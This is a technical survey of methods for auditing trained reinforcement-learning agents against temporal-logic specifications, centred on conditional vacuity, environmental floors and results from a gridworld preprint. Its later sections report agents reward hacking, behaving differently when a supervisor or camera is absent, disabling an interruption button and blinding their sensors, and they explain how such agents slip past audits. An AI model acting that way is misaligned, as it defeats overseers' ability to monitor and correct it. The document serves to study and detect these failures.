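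If the robot ignores the bell once, satisfaction falls to 0.90, because the request comes later and leaves time for only one attempt. If it ignores the bell at every step, no request ever occurs and satisfaction rises to 1. Someone who checked only single changes would therefore conclude that the specification discourages ignoring the bell, even though a policy that always ignores it does better.

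The same action values still give the effect of a permanent change if the auditor weights each difference by how often the changed policy reaches that pair. A robot that always ignores the bell is in the lobby at steps 0, 1 and 2, where the differences are −0.09, −0.90 and +1. They add up to 0.01, the rise from 0.99 to 1. The original policy never makes a decision in the lobby at steps 1 or 2, so the table omits the two largest terms. A permanent change is guaranteed to have no effect only if the difference is zero at every pair the changed policy can reach.

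Action values can also distinguish two avoiding policies that produce identical traces. Suppose two robots both ignore the bell forever, but in the state asked, one would fetch and the other would wait. Both have a satisfaction probability of 1, a conditional vacuity of 1 for grant and a trigger rate of 0. If the auditor makes each robot answer the bell at step 0, satisfaction falls to 0.99 for the robot that would fetch and to 0 for the other. The policy's own rollouts can't reveal this difference because it depends on decisions the agent has learned, or failed to learn, for states it no longer visits.

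### Ranking states by importance

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest published method, which decides where to test by ranking states by how much the choice of action there can change the probability of satisfying a safety property. The calculation is similar to the derivation above, but it assumes the best possible decisions afterwards, whereas the derivation assumes that the agent keeps following its policy. For the robot at step 0, the best continuation after ignoring the bell is to keep ignoring it, so the paper's calculation would give 1 for ignoring and 0.99 for answering.

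The algorithm queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, removes from the model the actions the policy did not choose there, and recomputes the best and worst possible outcomes. It stops when the two are close in every state. On a slippery grid with lava, it needed 33 queries to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing states at random required querying almost every state. The algorithm also checked controllers designed to be safe in a drone task with 25,517 states. At the two highest wind settings, the controllers behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 states where safe behaviour was possible.

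These results measure how safely a policy acts across the state space, not how much of its behaviour the specification constrains. But an auditor could use the bottom of the ranking to find where the specification leaves the policy unconstrained. The property allows any action in states that have a rank near zero and from which success is still possible. For a rule such as the request rule, the ranking would have to use the product MDP, because the importance of a decision depends on which obligations the agent has yet to meet. The method also requires a deterministic policy and a model of the environment.

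An auditor without a model can make the changes in simulation. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) describes "mutant executions", in which the agent takes a default action, such as continuing in the same direction, in chosen states. Comparing many of these runs shows which decisions matter most for achieving the objective. If the objective were satisfaction of the formula, the same comparison would estimate behaviour coverage, although detecting small effects would take many episodes.

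### Mutation testing and coverage criteria for agents

Most published coverage criteria for learned agents do not depend on the specification. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), criteria for deep reinforcement learning track which neurons activate across episodes or which parts of the action range the agent uses. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites an experiment with two DQN models on the game Mountain Car in which high neuron coverage was not linked to high reward. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects test cases that are difficult for a whole set of policies, then checks how well they cover the state space and which policies they cause to fail.

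Mutation testing plants faults in the agent or its training and checks whether the tests detect, or "kill", the resulting mutants. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) bases its mutations on real faults in reinforcement learning programs. The earlier *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that the result depends on the definition of a kill, and that modified environments exposed mutants that the training environment did not. The second finding matters when auditing an avoiding policy, because a fault in how the agent handles requests cannot show up in an environment where the agent always avoids them.

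*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) comes closer to behaviour coverage, though its agents are language models following a written workflow, not policies trained on a formula. Fourteen kinds of mutation, such as swapping one agent for another or making a tool fail, produced 1,873 mutants across ten benchmarks. The researchers ran 1,084 of them, repeating each test three times and taking a majority vote, for a total of 29,601 agent executions. They then counted how many mutants were killable under three criteria:

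| Criterion | Killable mutants | Share of the 1,084 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 983 | 91% |
| Outcome | 1,010 | 93% |
| Safety | 177 | 16% |

A designer who checked only the safety criterion would have missed about five in six of these changes, much as the request rule misses the storeroom door. The shares depend on which mutations the researchers chose. They also ran each mutant only on the requirements directly connected to the changed part, so they would not have counted an effect elsewhere in the workflow. Some of the missed changes may also be harmless. Bacchiani raises a related problem with mutating the formula, since a mutant equivalent to the original in the given environment cannot support any conclusion about cause.

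The nearest counterpart to specification coverage is in *Skill Coverage* (2026), which tests language-model agents on 87 tasks with documented skills. For each constraint in the documentation, a judge decides whether a run left it untested, satisfied it or violated it. Coverage is the share of constraints that a run tested, so a violation counts as covered. Like the trigger rate, coverage measures how often requirements were tested, not how well the agent met them. The paper also keeps the task pass rate separate, since an agent can pass a task without exercising every documented behaviour.

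## Telling forced avoidance from chosen avoidance

A conditional vacuity of 1 means that an obligation made no difference in any successful episode. The map may have no successful route that meets the trigger, or it may have one that the agent never learned to take. The result may also be harmless, as when a traffic light turns green in rotation whether or not a car is waiting. An auditor needs to compare the score with a baseline to tell these cases apart.

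### The environmental floor

The environmental floor is the lowest conditional vacuity that any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability η. Bacchiani introduced it. With the ratio identity derived earlier, it becomes

V_min(η) = min Pr(φ′) / Pr(φ), over all policies with Pr(φ) ≥ η,

where φ′ is the strengthened formula. Subtracting the floor from a policy's own score leaves the vacuity that the environment did not force. If an agent scores 1 on a map with a floor of 0, it avoided an obligation that it could have met. If the floor is 1, every policy that succeeds often enough gets the same score.

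The condition on η is needed because V is computed only over successful episodes. Without it, a policy that succeeds once in a thousand episodes, and discharges the obligation in that one, would lower the floor to 0.

### Turning the ratio into linear programs

There are infinitely many stochastic policies, so an auditor can't try them all but can instead search over occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Let xₜ(s, q, a) be the probability that at step t the environment is in state s, the monitor is in state q and the agent takes action a. The monitor has to track both φ and φ′, as the request rule's monitor does with its states silent, owing and settled.

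These numbers can't be negative, and at step 0 they must add up to the initial probability of each pair (s, q). After that, the probability of leaving a pair must equal the probability of arriving there:

Σ xₜ₊₁(s′, q′, a) = Σ xₜ(s, q, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

The left-hand sum runs over actions, and the right-hand sum runs over all s, q and a for which reading the label L(s′) moves the monitor from q to q′. Any numbers that meet these conditions correspond to a policy that chooses a in (s, q) with probability xₜ(s, q, a) divided by the sum of xₜ(s, q, ·) over all actions.

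Pr(φ) and Pr(φ′) are both sums of the probabilities of ending in particular monitor states, so they are linear in x, but their ratio is not. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimising the numerator and maximising the denominator separately doesn't work, because different policies may achieve the two optima. For example, a policy that walks straight into a hole has Pr(φ′) = 0, but this doesn't help find a successful policy with low vacuity.

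The solution is to guess a value λ for the floor and test it. Since Pr(φ) is positive, a policy has V ≤ λ exactly when

Pr(φ′) − λ · Pr(φ) ≤ 0.

With λ fixed, this condition is linear in x, so a linear program can determine whether any occupancy measure meets it together with the flow conditions and Pr(φ) ≥ η. If one does, the floor is at most λ, and otherwise it is higher. Bacchiani finds the floor by bisection, testing the midpoint of the remaining interval and discarding half of it each time. Češka and colleagues use the same approach for conditional probabilities in general, and prove that it needs at most ⌈log₂(1/(2ε))⌉ tests to come within ε of the answer, which is nine tests for ε = 0.001.

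Their problem sets no minimum on the satisfaction probability, so each test takes less computation. In a model without cycles, such as a product that counts steps, such a test takes time proportional to the size of the model. Adding a minimum turns each test into a multi-objective query, which optimises one quantity while keeping another above a threshold. For example, a query in the Storm tutorial by Volk and colleagues finds the maximum expected game length among policies that win at least 60% of the time.

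Some cases need no linear program. Bacchiani uses a shortcut for root-necessary occurrences, such as goal in FrozenLake, where every success is a witness, so the floor is 0. Another of Bacchiani's methods lists every deterministic plan. When the environment is deterministic and the start is fixed, a plan that produces a witness has Pr(φ) = 1 and V = 0, so the floor is 0 if such a plan exists and 1 if only vacuous successes do. With four moves, listing every plan is feasible over eight steps (65,536 plans) but not over 22 (about 18 trillion). A search through the product MDP can find a witness without listing them.

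### A fork with two routes

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. One route crosses an act cell, after which the agent manages to reset 90% of the time. The other route avoids act. Both lead to the goal, and the specification is F goal ∧ G(act → F reset). Let x be the probability of taking the route through act, which is the only free number in the occupancy measure. Then

Pr(φ) = 1 − 0.1x, Pr(φ′) = 1 − x and V = (1 − x) / (1 − 0.1x).

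V falls as x rises, so its floor is its value at the largest x that η allows. If a builder then closes the route through act, x is always 0 and the floor is 1.

| η | Largest x allowed | Floor with both routes | Floor without the act route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bisection for η = 0.95 starts with λ = 0.5. The smallest value of Pr(φ′) − 0.5 · Pr(φ) is 0.025, at x = 0.5, so the floor is above 0.5. At λ = 0.75 the smallest value is −0.2125, so the floor is at most 0.75. Three more tests place the floor between 0.5 and 0.53125, and its exact value is 0.526.

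An agent that always avoids act has V = 1 on both maps. At η = 0.9, the floor is 0 on the original map and 1 on the map with one route. At η = 1, the floor is 1 on both maps, because no policy that ever crosses act can succeed every time. Whether avoidance counts as forced therefore depends on how much failure the auditor would accept, so it seems best to report the floor at several values of η.

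A low η causes a different problem, because it allows policies that nobody would want. Suppose a request is present at the start of half of all episodes, and an agent can always grant it and reach the goal. At η = 1 the floor is 0.5. At η = 0.5 it is 0, because a policy could deliberately miss the goal whenever there is no request, leaving only successes that are witnesses.

Bacchiani's floor also does not account for task reward. If the route through act yields 7 points and the other route yields 10, an agent has a good reason to avoid act even though the floor at η = 0.9 is 0. Expected return is linear in x, so the auditor can add a minimum return to the linear program as a constraint. Requiring an average of at least 9.4 points limits x to 0.2 and raises the floor to 0.82. This constraint is a small extension of the published definition.

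Even a floor of 1 can have more than one cause. If no policy can reach act, the conditional rule holds whatever the agent does. *Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel) studies the equivalent case in model checking, where a component is correct solely because of the model of its environment. If the agent can reach act but can never reset, the floor is also 1. In that case, a careless agent would break the rule, and a careful one deserves some credit for avoiding act. An auditor can distinguish these cases by computing the highest trigger rate of any policy, which is 0 only when no policy can reach act.

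### Matched-reference excess

There may be no learning algorithm that would find the policy that achieves the floor, so Bacchiani's other baseline uses trained policies. For each policy π, the matched set contains the trained policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of π's and whose task return differs from π's by at most 5% of the range between the highest and lowest return. The matched-reference excess is V(π) minus the average V of the other policies in the set.

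Bacchiani leaves π out of the average because including it would pull the average towards π's own score. In a matched set of n policies, including π would multiply the excess by (n − 1)/n, which would halve it for two policies but reduce it by less than 1% for 150.

Suppose ten policies all match one another, five from each of two reward schemes. Under sparse acceptance all five avoid the trigger, while under acceptance-distance shaping two avoid it and three meet the obligation. Each avoiding policy has V = 1, and the other nine average 6/9, so its excess is +0.33. Each policy that meets the obligation has V = 0 and an excess of −0.78. The average excess is +0.33 for sparse acceptance and −0.33 for shaping, which suggests that the reward scheme affects avoidance, but with only five runs each, the difference could also be luck. Bacchiani estimates this uncertainty by resampling the trained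 policies, rather than individual traces, and recomputing the matched sets each time.

When all the policies behave the same way, each has an excess of 0, whether all ten avoided the trigger or all ten met the obligation. The statistic can't detect behavior that every learner shares, so the auditor still needs the floor. Bacchiani uses the label "invariance" for an obligation whose role is the same under every reward scheme. That label can rest on either a floor or uniform results among the trained policies, but only the floor shows that the environment forced the result. With uniform results alone, the learners may all have preferred the same easy route.

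The matching tolerances also limit which kinds of avoidance the excess can detect. At the fork, a policy that crosses act succeeds 90% of the time and one that avoids it always succeeds. The gap of 0.1 is too large for them to match, so the excess never compares them. They would match if the agent could reset 99% of the time. The excess therefore mostly detects avoidance that comes from indifference and misses avoidance by agents that had a substantial risk to escape. The return tolerance can also be too loose. If one disaster loses 1,000 points, 5% of the range is at least 50 points, and two policies would still match even if one took a detour that substantially lowered its return.

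### Ranking results by how surprising they are

Neither baseline indicates whether a vacuity result matters. In 2013, Ben-David and Kupferman proposed the ranking described earlier to help designers set aside false alarms such as the traffic light. A result ranks higher if its strengthened formula is less likely to hold when a coin toss decides each proposition at each step. G ¬req has probability 0 on infinite traces, so it ranks above G F grant, which has probability 1. They don't dismiss low-ranked results, which may reveal a regularity the designer didn't know about.

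Many results tie under this ranking because every formula that begins with G has probability 0 or 1. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore also consider the drop, Pr(φ) − Pr(φ′), which is how much less likely the strengthened formula is than the original. They refine this measure by removing the outer G and comparing what remains. The table applies their worked example to the request rule and to a stricter rule that requires a grant at the next step.

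| Rule | Strengthened formula | Its probability | Drop | Drop without the outer G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F grant) | G ¬req | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| G(req → F grant) | G F grant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G(req → X grant) | G ¬req | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| G(req → X grant) | G X grant | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Three results tie as the most alarming when ranked by probability alone. Ranking them by the drop puts the absence of requests under the request rule first, because random behaviour almost surely satisfies that rule but almost never avoids requests forever. The same strengthened formula is less surprising under the stricter rule, because random behaviour almost never satisfies that rule either.

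The values change on finite traces. A random trace of n steps contains no request with probability 2⁻ⁿ. G F grant has probability 1/2 at any length, because it depends only on the last step. The request rule no longer has probability 1. If the last step has a grant (probability 1/2), the rule holds. If it has a request and no grant (probability 1/4), the rule fails. If it has neither, the same test applies to the step before it. The rule therefore holds with probability 2/3 + 4⁻ⁿ/3, so on long traces the drop approaches 2/3 for G ¬req and 1/6 for G F grant. G ¬req still has the larger drop on any trace longer than one step, but the harmless result, G F grant, now has a drop above zero because some random traces end without a grant and still leave no request unanswered.

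### A random policy in the actual environment

In FrozenLake, coin tosses would put the agent on a goal and in a hole at the same time on a quarter of all steps, because the tosses don't depend on the map. A policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random in the actual environment gives a more realistic baseline. The auditor computes how often this policy satisfies φ′ and compares that with how often the trained policy does. This use of the baseline for vacuity is derived from the definitions and is not a published method.

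Telling forced avoidance from chosen avoidance has a precedent in work on learning rules from examples. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) infers which rule a demonstrator is following. Always satisfying a rule is weak evidence of following it if random actions would usually satisfy it too, so the paper scores each candidate rule by its information gain over random actions. If the demonstrator always satisfies a rule and random actions satisfy it with probability p, the gain is log₂(1/p) bits. An auditor can treat the trained policy as the demonstrator and "never trigger the obligation" as the candidate rule.

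The storeroom robot from the previous section can answer a bell or ignore it at each of three steps. A robot that chooses at random ignores the bell throughout with probability 1/8, so a trained robot that always ignores it scores 3 bits. The random robot satisfies the request rule in 59% of episodes and has a conditional vacuity of 0.21, compared with 1 for the trained robot. If the lobby instead offered ten actions, only one of which answered the bell, a random robot would ignore the bell throughout in 73% of episodes, and the same trained behaviour would score less than half a bit.

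This example also shows a weakness, since a designer could change the score just by splitting one action into several. The baseline can also exaggerate how deliberate the avoidance was, because an agent that walks straight to its goal crosses fewer cells than one that wanders, and may miss act for that reason alone. Finally, a random policy may almost never complete the task. If only one 20-move path through a maze leads to the goal and each step allows four moves, random choices find it about once in a trillion episodes. In that case, the auditor should apply the baseline to the conditional rule alone.

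### Requirements and scale

| Baseline | What the auditor needs | In large environments |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental floor | transition probabilities and a list of states | exact computation becomes infeasible |
| Matched-reference excess | many trained policies | possible if repeated training is affordable |
| Coin-toss probability | the formula | unaffected |
| Uniformly random policy | a simulator | possible by sampling |

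The floor becomes infeasible to compute first, because its linear program has a variable for every combination of step, environment state, monitor state and action. A 16-cell grid with four moves, a three-state monitor and 20 steps needs 3,840 variables. The board game in the Storm tutorial has about 29,000 state-action pairs and would need about 1.8 million. A robot arm with six joints, each in one of 100 positions, has a trillion arrangements, even without counting steps or actions.

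Matched-reference excess needs no model of the environment, but each policy needs enough episodes to place it within the tolerance of 0.02. Guaranteeing an estimate within one percentage point takes 9,701 episodes per policy, or about 1.5 million for 150 policies. For large environments, Bacchiani suggests matching policies by the similarity of their summary statistics instead.

How hard the coin-toss probability is to compute depends only on the formula. Computing it exactly is PSPACE-complete, but Ben-David and Kupferman give a linear-time estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. The estimate can be wrong when the parts are related. For example, it gives "p and not p" a probability of 1/4 instead of 0. For random actions in a real environment, exact computation is also hard in general, though Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did it in an average of 0.4 seconds per formula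 in a small grid world.

In place of the exact floor, Bacchiani proposes sample-based optimisation or statistical model checking, which would make the result a statistical claim. The floor still can't be higher than the conditional vacuity of any policy whose satisfaction probability is at least η, so an auditor who trains one policy that reliably triggers and discharges the obligation has shown that avoidance was not forced. Failing to train such a policy doesn't show that avoidance was forced, because the learning algorithm may have missed one that exists.

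## What the checks found in trained agents

Bacchiani's preprint appears to be the only published study that measures conditional vacuity in trained agents. In one of its ten learning tasks, the reward scheme changed how often agents avoided an obligation they could have met without any disadvantage. In four others, the reward made no clear difference to vacuity. In the remaining five, agents trained with at least one of the rewards did not reliably satisfy the specification, so comparing their vacuity would have been premature.

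### The experiments

Bacchiani trained agents with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. He compared three rewards: the task's own reward, which ignores the formula; sparse acceptance; and acceptance-distance shaping. All the agents could see the monitor's state, even those whose reward ignored it. In most tasks he trained 50 agents per reward, each with a different random seed.

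The environments are small enough to compute the best possible policy exactly. Training stopped at the first of several preset episode counts where the agent was within a millionth of the best achievable reward, or at the largest count if it never got that close. The standard limits were 3,000 episodes for shaping, 10,000 for the task reward and 50,000 for sparse acceptance, but some difficult tasks ran longer. Bacchiani then computed satisfaction probability and conditional vacuity exactly from the product MDP, so the uncertainty in the results comes from differences between training runs, not from sampling episodes.

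The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and nobody appears to have published a replication, although the code and data are public. Bacchiani acknowledges that the small environments are a limitation, especially for conclusions about neural networks or continuous control.

### FrozenLake

FrozenLake is the task where the reward mattered. The rule G(act → F reset) requires an agent that enters an act cell to eventually visit a reset cell. The environmental floor for reset is 0, because one safe route to the goal passes through both kinds of cell. An agent that avoided act could therefore have taken this route with the same satisfaction probability and the same task return.

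Bacchiani reports the matched-reference excess, which compares each policy's vacuity with that of similarly successful policies. The excess was positive in 44 of 50 runs under sparse acceptance.

| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoided act (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 (57%) |
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 (88%) |
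| Acceptance-distance shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

The counts in the last column are not published but follow from the other figures. On a deterministic map, a deterministic policy has a vacuity of either 0 or 1. Only a vacuity of 1 can give a positive excess, so 44 sparse-acceptance policies avoided act. One task-only policy failed the formula, which leaves 149. If all 149 match one another, these counts reproduce the three published averages to three decimals.

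The task reward ignores the formula, so 57% is roughly how often agents avoid act when the rule has no effect on their reward. Sparse acceptance raised this to 88%, and chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand comparisons. The gap between 57% and the 48% under shaping could easily be due to chance. The negative excess for shaping arises mostly because the comparison set includes the sparse-acceptance policies, and without them it would average about −0.05. It therefore doesn't show that shaping made agents meet the obligation more often than the task reward did.

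Sparse acceptance did not make avoidance more rewarding. Over a whole episode, the intermediate rewards in Bacchiani's shaping cancel except for a start term that the policy can't affect and an end term that depends on acceptance. Both rewards therefore have the same best policies, but the agents differed in which of those policies they found. A plausible explanation, which Bacchiani does not test, is that an agent moving at random gets no reward after entering act unless it also finds reset. Its first rewarded episodes would then mostly be ones that avoid act, and it would learn to repeat them.

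The vacuity measure does not distinguish an agent that learned to reset because the rule required it from one that passed through the reset cell by accident. In the reconstructed counts, 21 of the 49 successful task-only policies entered act and later visited reset, although neither cell affected their reward. These policies score 0 for vacuity, as would an agent that had learned the rule. A low score shows only that the reset was necessary to satisfy the formula on that trace.

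Bacchiani reran the comparison with rewards ten times smaller and ten times larger, with different learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, an algorithm that takes its own exploratory actions into account. He argues that these checks make it hard to dismiss the result as an accident of one seed or reward scale. However, they all use the same task, and he added its reset rule for the audit. Both routes are equally good, so the experiment measures how learners choose when they have no reason to prefer either. It provides no evidence about agents that avoid a trigger because they might fail afterwards, or because they are rewarded for having no outstanding obligation. It also can't show how often avoidance occurs in tasks designed for other purposes.

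### Taxi, OfficeWorld and Water Tank

In Taxi, the agent has 22 steps to pick up and drop off a passenger. If it triggers a maintenance warning, it must then visit the maintenance location. All 15 policies, five per reward, delivered the passenger without triggering the warning, so the maintenance visit has a vacuity of 1 for every policy. Bacchiani calls this invariance and says the environment fixes the clause's role. For Taxi, he supports this only with the uniform results and not with a floor, so the agents may have had an alternative.

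One version of OfficeWorld forbids the agent from stepping on decorations. The map has a route that avoids them without any drawback, and agents trained with every reward took it. Conditional vacuity can't detect that the rule was easy to follow, because a plain prohibition, like the one on holes in FrozenLake, scores 0 for any policy that succeeds.

The other version lets the agent collect coffee and mail in either order. All 300 policies satisfied the formula and earned the same task return. Bacchiani gets the count of 300 by multiplying three rewards, 50 seeds and two audited occurrences, one for each order, so there may be only 150 separate training runs. Each order was idle in about half of the runs, and the choice of reward made no measurable difference. This vacuity is harmless because one order is enough to complete the task.

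In Water Tank, unlike in Taxi, agents cannot avoid the trigger. A controller opens and closes a valve to keep the water level within bounds, and after each switch it must keep the new setting for two more steps. Agents trained with sparse acceptance or shaping satisfied the specification with probability close to 1, and the vacuity of both switching rules was 0. Bacchiani attributes the zero vacuity to the tank's dynamics, which force the controller to switch. The best policy for the task reward alone earned more reward by satisfying the specification less often.

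To satisfy the Water Tank formula, a controller must also avoid switching at the end of an episode. Under the strong next operator, a switch that takes effect in the last two steps violates the rule, because too few steps remain to hold the new setting. The controller's earlier switches keep its vacuity at 0, so the score doesn't reflect this avoidance.

### Agents that failed the specification

The remaining tasks come from published benchmarks. The table shows how many training runs reached the highest possible satisfaction probability, which is 0.5 for Safe Interruptibility and 1 for the others.

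| Task | Task reward only | Sparse acceptance | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield grid, 9×9 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Shield grid, 15×9 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Safe Interruptibility | at most 3 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Whisky and Gold | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

In the Shield grids, a robot must visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting walls. The larger grid adds a moving opponent, and the smaller one has bombs. Learners trained with shaping succeeded within 3,000 episodes, while those trained on the task reward still failed after a million and those trained on sparse acceptance after two million. This is strong evidence that the reward determined whether these learners succeeded, but it doesn't show that the task is too hard without shaping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*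 (2017), which introduced the grids, an unshielded Q-learning agent reached the top score on the 9×9 grid as long as its penalties were not too large. Bacchiani's learner keeps separate values for every step of the episode, so it can't reuse at one step what it learned at another, which may explain some of the difference.

The other three tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments designed to expose unsafe behaviour. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can reach the goal by a shortcut across a punishment tile or by a longer path around it. A coin toss decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent is punished for crossing the tile only if one is. The designers want it to take the longer path either way. Bacchiani writes this as F goal ∧ G(supervisor_absent → ¬punishment).

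*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the payoffs. The shortcut earns 47 points without the supervisor and 17 with the supervisor, after the punishment, while the longer path always earns 41. An agent trained on the task reward therefore does best by taking the longer path when supervised and the shortcut when not. This satisfies the formula in half of its episodes, as all 50 task-only agents did. Sparse acceptance gives no reward for breaking the rule, so agents trained on it presumably stayed at 0.5 because they never learned to take the longer path when unsupervised.

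Bacchiani gives no conditional vacuity for this task, but it follows from the definitions for an agent that uses the best task-only policy. The trigger depends on a coin toss, so its rate is 0.5, and the discharge rate is 0. Punishment therefore has a vacuity of 1. It would have the same vacuity for an agent that avoids the trigger, but this agent can't avoid it and breaks the rule every time the trigger occurs.

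Safe Interruptibility has a corridor cell that stops the agent for the rest of the episode with probability 0.5, and a button that disables the interruption. The task reward favours pressing the button, and 47 of 50 task-only agents pressed it. Agents trained with either formula-based reward left the button alone and reached the goal half the time. In Whisky and Gold, drinking the whisky makes all later actions unreliable. The best policy for the task reward avoids the whisky, but 23 of the 50 task-only agents needed more than the standard amount of training to learn this. The formulas for these two tasks contain only goals and prohibitions, so the results provide no evidence about agents that avoid a trigger.

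### Neural-network agents

No published study appears to have measured conditional vacuity in a neural-network policy. The closest evidence comes from the same gridworlds, where Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow is an extension of the DQN. In Absent Supervisor, both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. By the formula above, they broke the rule when its trigger occurred instead of avoiding the trigger.

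In the interruption task, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it. Rainbow is based on Q-learning, but Bacchiani's task-only agents, which also used Q-learning, learned to press the button. Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow's result depended on updating its values with the action the interruption forced, not the one the agent had chosen. An audit of one implementation of a task may therefore not apply to another.

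In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the gridworlds. For Absent Supervisor, they compared the reward that the model observed with a hidden score that always counts the punishment. For four models from 2025 with no training on the task, the observed reward was on average 13.5 to 17.1 points higher than the hidden score. Each unsupervised crossing of the tile adds 30 points to this difference, so the models crossed it without supervision about once every two episodes, about as often as the supervisor was absent. They also crossed it in supervised episodes, so they weren't yet adapting to the supervisor.

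The 14-billion-parameter model, the largest that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the observed reward, probably did adapt. It reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. With the payoffs above, an agent that always takes the shortcut can average at most 32 observed points, so the model must have taken the longer path in most supervised episodes. The 15-point gap between its two scores is what crossing the tile in every unsupervised episode would produce. Çağatan and Zhao do not draw this inference, which relies on approximate figures from training that stopped before it had fully converged.

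The checks also found behaviour that only looked safe. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect and walked into it. Its behaviour met the requirement for an unrelated reason, as did that of the FrozenLake agents that passed through the reset cell by chance.

### Avoiders that escape the checks

The checks reliably flag a policy that never triggers its obligation. In FrozenLake, by the reconstructed counts, 96 of the 149 successful policies scored 1 on a map with a floor of 0, so each avoided an obligation it could have met. A policy that mostly avoids the trigger can still go unflagged if its traces contain a trigger and a response. The following examples, derived from the definitions, involve a robot that must satisfy G(req → F grant) by fetching an item whenever a visitor rings a bell.

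| What the robot does | Trigger rate in the audit | Discharge rate in the audit | Vacuity of grant in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the nearest of ten bells and avoids the rest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids all bells, but a ringing phone sets off the req label in 90% of episodes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Answers bells only when a camera is present, as it is in every audited episode | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that answers one bell meets one easy obligation per episode, then avoids the corridor with the other nine bells. The environmental floor doesn't help, because the robot already scores 0. If comparable robots avoid every bell, its matched-reference excess will be negative, which makes it look better than they do. The auditor can expose it by giving each bell its own label and rule, because the grant then has a vacuity of 1 in nine of the ten rules. This works only if the auditor guesses what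 separates easy triggers from hard ones, which could be the time of day or the weight of the item instead of the location.

The audit fails when the labels are wrong, because the monitor reads only the labels. In the second row of the table, the robot passes the storeroom in every episode, so the monitor records a grant after each false request. Missed triggers cause the opposite error. If a robot ignores a bell in every episode but the label misses the bell in 98% of episodes, the audit gives a satisfaction probability of 0.98 and a vacuity of 1. A robot that always breaks the rule then looks like one that rarely hears a bell. A floor computed from the same labels has the same error.

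Label errors are common outside simulations and, according to *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), can quickly make an agent's estimate of the monitor state diverge from the true one. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac (2026) developed a method that learns reward machines from noisy labels and performs about as well as handcrafted machines. That helps an agent learn the task, but an auditor still needs an independent record of what happened, for example from people checking a sample of episodes.

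An agent may also learn to corrupt the labels. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and a bucket over its head makes every plant look watered. Both of their deep learning agents learned to use the bucket. Under the rule "if a plant is dry, water it", an agent that kept the bucket on would never observe the trigger. The vacuity check would flag this, but it could not distinguish the agent from one in a garden where nothing dries out. Knowing how often plants dry out can help distinguish them. A watered plant has a 3% chance of drying at each step, so it has only about a 5% chance of going 100 steps without drying. A long record with no dry plants therefore suggests a faulty sensor.

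Even an exact computation will miss the behaviour of the robot that responds to the camera if the auditor's model always includes a camera. The computation will give a vacuity of 0, but if 95% of the robot's working episodes have no camera, its vacuity at work will be 0.95. Leike and colleagues compare such behaviour to the diesel cars that changed how they ran when they detected an emissions test. The Absent Supervisor environment reveals this behaviour because half its episodes have no supervisor and each episode is labelled as supervised or not. An auditor who tested the 14-billion-parameter model only in supervised episodes would have seen it take the safe path most of the time.

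Even if an audit includes a few episodes without a camera, the auditor has to report the trigger rate separately for episodes with and without one. If 1% of the audited episodes had no camera and the auditor reported only the average, the robot's vacuity would be 0.01, which looks excellent.

### When the designer wants avoidance

Some triggers are themselves failures, and a good policy should avoid them. The original safety rule for the 9×9 Shield grid says that the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Bacchiani's formula for the same grid contains

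G(bomb_streak_3 → X ¬bomb_contact),

which requires the robot to be off the bomb one step after the trigger. If bomb_streak_3 means three consecutive steps on a bomb, as its name suggests, the robot has already broken the original rule by the time the trigger occurs. A robot that never lingers on a bomb has a vacuity of 1 for bomb_contact, and its designers would be pleased. One that waits three steps and then leaves has a vacuity of 0.

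When two policies are equally successful, Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the one that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards it. This is sensible for FrozenLake if the designer wants evidence that the agent can reset. Bacchiani does not apply the advice to this grid, where it would favour the robot that stays on bombs for too long.

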